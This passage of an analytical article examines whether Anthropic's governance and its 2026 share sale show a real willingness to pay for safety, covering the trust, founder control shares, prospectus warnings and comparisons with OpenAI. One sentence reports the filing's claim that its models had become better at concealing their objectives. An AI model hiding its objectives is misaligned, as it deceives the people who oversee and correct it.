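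Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepted that the acts on Amodei's list came at substantial cost and did not think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did, "including in ways not obvious to the public". Even an honorable choice is weak evidence about the company that made it if the choice was forced, since an indifferent company might have been forced into it too. He also separated two questions that the exchange had conflated, writing that Anthropic could be the best of the leading developers and still not be good enough for the problem it faces.

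### Seventy billion dollars in shares

The gift of stock is far larger than anything else on Amodei's list. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the $83 each that investors paid in the November share sale. The ban on Chinese-owned customers, by comparison, cost perhaps $300 million a year.

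A gift of this kind makes every other shareholder's stake slightly smaller, but it doesn't require the company to sell less or train its models more slowly. The seven co-founders each owned about 240 million shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, so employees and outside investors bore about nine-tenths of the cost. The fund gains when Anthropic's share price rises, so the people who run it may want the company to grow quickly.

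The founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At $83 a share, each would give up about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. If they keep the pledge, it is less likely that they are motivated by money. But the pledge would not reduce their power, because Anthropic's share structure lets them keep their say over the controlling vote even if they give away 98% of their stock.

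Anthropic also matches donations by its staff. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the matching program added $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter. Without those charges, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a $567 million loss. Giving on this scale is unusual and may do a lot of good, but it doesn't show whether a company would delay the release of a dangerous model.

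### What Anthropic told investors

Five days after Amodei's reply, Anthropic published its prospectus. Near the start, the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic had been blunter about the consequences in a draft that Reuters saw in September, warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of the shares, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

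Anthropic also told investors that it might hold models back, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Before each release, an internal team studies the model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use.

The political warnings in the filing were unusually specific. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The risks listed in the filing were investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy,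 and that it expected to continue. This supports Amodei's claim that his political items were costly, because the company was telling prospective shareholders that it expected to keep doing something that might lose them money.

Observers disagreed about how frank the rest of the document was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the warnings, which fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared the document with what Anthropic says elsewhere and thought the company was downplaying both the danger and its own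 willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. It would give outside evaluators access to its work, but it treated Amodei's other September proposals as measures for the whole industry. Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

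That ambition changes how an outsider should read one of the safety disclosures. In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reports. On November 10 it amended the filing again to say it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Meeting the definition brings extra safety requirements. But an investor who had read the business plan could take the disclosure as good news, so Anthropic probably gave up little by including it.

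On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining, a small unilateral slowdown but more than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. The delay would have been a better test of Anthropic's priorities if Amodei had announced it before the sale. The base offering was worth about $81 billion, so a 1% drop in price on the news would have cost the sellers roughly $800 million.

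### Which parts of the structure bind

Anthropic's warning that it may put safety first does not oblige it to do so. In some ways the warning makes restraint easier, because shareholders who knew that delays were possible will find it harder to sue over one. Anthropic could get into legal trouble if it has lied about its present safety process, but it has not promised investors that it will delay any particular model.

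Anthropic's legal form works in a similar way. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other considerations, so if Anthropic's directors turn down revenue for the sake of safety, the law gives them a defense.

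The law does much less to stop directors who neglect safety. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People a dangerous model might harm can't sue under this rule. Courts also defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision, so a board that sincerely concluded that humanity was better off with Anthropic in the lead would probably win.

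The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a single special share that lets them choose directors. In late October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research group; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

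The share sale changed how the seven directors get their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, describes the earlier arrangement, and Ortutay describes the new one.

| Before the share sale | After the share sale |
|---|---|
| The Trust chose four directors | The Trust chooses three directors outright |
| Ordinary shareholders chose two | The Trust nominates a fourth, but a board committee must consent to the appointment or removal |
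| Investors with preferred shares chose one | Shareholders choose three, and the founders have 50.1% of their votes |

Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to run it, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The founders gained power over both groups that might have overruled them. Outside investors lost the seat they used to fill, and the Trust can no longer be sure of a majority that the founders have not approved.

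The founders' 50.1% comes from another single share, which carries no right to profits. The seven founders own a company that holds the share and votes as most of them decide. If they can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Other employees get shares that vote only on certain matters, and Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

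The founders' share is poor evidence that they care about safety, because founders of all kinds like to keep control. Mark Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta, and Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Trust is better evidence, because a founder who wanted only money or power would have little reason to let unpaid outsiders choose directors. However, the new consent rule reduces what the founders gave up.

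One difficulty Patell and Guest identified is that an actor's aims can change when new people take charge. The founders' control helps with this, because a hedge fund can't buy enough shares to replace the board and cancel the biology filters. But it offers little protection if the founders change their minds.

### Who could make Anthropic stop

Amodei wrote in his November essay that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Critics of the prospectus say it protects Anthropic's freedom to be careful without requiring the company to be.

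Sharma, who advises on AI standards, asks who at Anthropic could insist on a delay that the chief executive opposed. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Approval from the board and the Trust is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Outside shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, such a stake would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the terms, but they are the parties the terms are supposed to restrain or empower.

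Gadinis also points out that the Trust can't make everyday decisions, so trustees who disagreed with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and they might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like people chosen to run a company well rather than experts in AI safety. None of the four he wrote about is known mainly for work on AI.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that no company has found a way to make itself behave well against the wishes of everyone in charge. Anthropic's structure keeps people who say they worry about AI in charge and protects them from shareholders who don't. Its board also has a safety and risk committee. Gadinis expects the listing to help too, because a public company has to publish its finances and answer investors' questions. That would make broken promises easier to notice, even if nobody could sue the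 company over them.

Sharma also thinks a company should set aside the money for a pause, and suggests working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably afford one. It had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, over roughly two decades. Spread evenly, that comes to about $11 billion every 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and it could keep selling its existing models during the delay. The actual payments will be uneven, and Anthropic might not be able to afford a halt of several years. It is also uncertain whether anyone would insist on a short pause.

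Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider their safeguards as they lost customers to Chinese models with fewer restrictions. No public benefit corporation of Anthropic's size has faced that choice. The publicly traded ones so far include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Both are much smaller, and their products are much less dangerous.

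### Safety as a selling point

Some of Anthropic's caution brings in customers. Amodei told Kahn in 2025 that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said its customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than competing models.

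There is also evidence that Anthropic did well with businesses, though not all of it is reliable. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, published survey data that gave the company about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures. Data the companies gave investors that summer showed Anthropic earning $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI $2.9 billion.

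Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at the work they cared about, particularly programming, so safety probably wasn't the main reason for this success. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, began using it in its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time for compiling clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Customers like these might have bought Claude even if its maker had no reputation for caution.

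"Safety" also means different things to a bank and to someone worried about catastrophe. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and won't leak its secrets. A company that works on these problems recovers its spending by selling a better product, as with Quek's reducible costs. The bank gains much less from a filter that blocks strangers' questions about viruses. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biology filters to sell against it, and that biologists joke about the filters. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, reports that developers and corporate advisers had complained to her that the company was rigid on matters such as how long it keeps data.

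A reputation for safety reduces the net cost of some sacrifices more than others. If Anthropic's reputation brought in 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, that reputation was worth about $680 million a year, more than twice the highest estimate of what the ban on Chinese-owned customers originally cost. But Anthropic would have kept most of that reputation without the ban, since its research and published policies also contributed. Outsiders would need to know how many customers the ban itself attracted to calculate its net cost, and it probably attracted very few.

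Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to assess because it may have both attracted and repelled customers. Consumers downloaded Claude in large numbers, but the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### How the market received the shares

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it was a public benefit corporation. If so, the share sale could have shown how much investors expected the company's principles to cost them, but too much else was happening to isolate that effect.

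Olson wrote a week before the share sale that Anthropic's expected valuation had fallen to about $1.3 trillion, from the $2 trillion people had mentioned only weeks earlier. Investors might have been reacting to the prospectus, but the Nasdaq index had also fallen about 6% in a month, and Anthropic's computing costs had just grown faster than its revenue. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and the price closed 17% higher on November 19, the first day of trading. Within a week, according to *Fortune*, the shares had fallen below $83, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price.

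Anthropic's safety policies barely changed during those two weeks, so they can't explain most of these movements. The sums involved are also too small to detect in the company's valuation. A 1% change in a $1.5 trillion valuation is $15 billion, about 50 times the highest estimate of the ban's yearly cost. Investors could have considered every sacrifice on Amodei's list and still cared far more about next year's sales.

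The successful sale did not show that investors approved of the governance either. Large funds generally dislike having so little say, but they often buy anyway. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Investors may have accepted the founders' control as a usual condition of owning part of a fast-growing company. The sale does show that a company can warn the public in writing that it may put its mission before profit and still raise an enormous amount of money, which weakens the excuse that investors would never allow a company to put its mission first.

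### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove its directors. When OpenAI took this form in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

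On paper, OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to leave profit out. OpenAI also made its promises to public officials who can take it to court, which Schelling would have counted in the promises' favor. Axios seems wrong to have considered Anthropic's legal duty more important than OpenAI's foundation, if the question is who can enforce caution.

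OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt such arrangements. Its nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it gave way after nearly all the employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave. When the new structure began, most of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overruling themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from its management, but they could face a similar revolt if they tried to stop a release the founders and staff wanted. OpenAI has also put off its own share sale, so it does not yet answer to public shareholders.

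Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. With no customers, it would never have to choose between meeting a launch date and testing for another month.

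The company was new and had no finished model, so it had few sales to lose, although giving up all sales before it reached superintelligence looks like the largest sacrifice of all. Investors still paid for a share of what it might eventually earn, and by April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion. A founder who cared only about money might make the same choice if he thought superintelligence would be worth far more than anything he could sell in the meantime. Depending on investors also brings pressure, because they can stop funding the company if a rival seems closer to the goal.

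The promise was also easy to change. In a podcast interview in November 2025, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time and there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. He may well be right, but nobody outside the company could have held him to the original plan.
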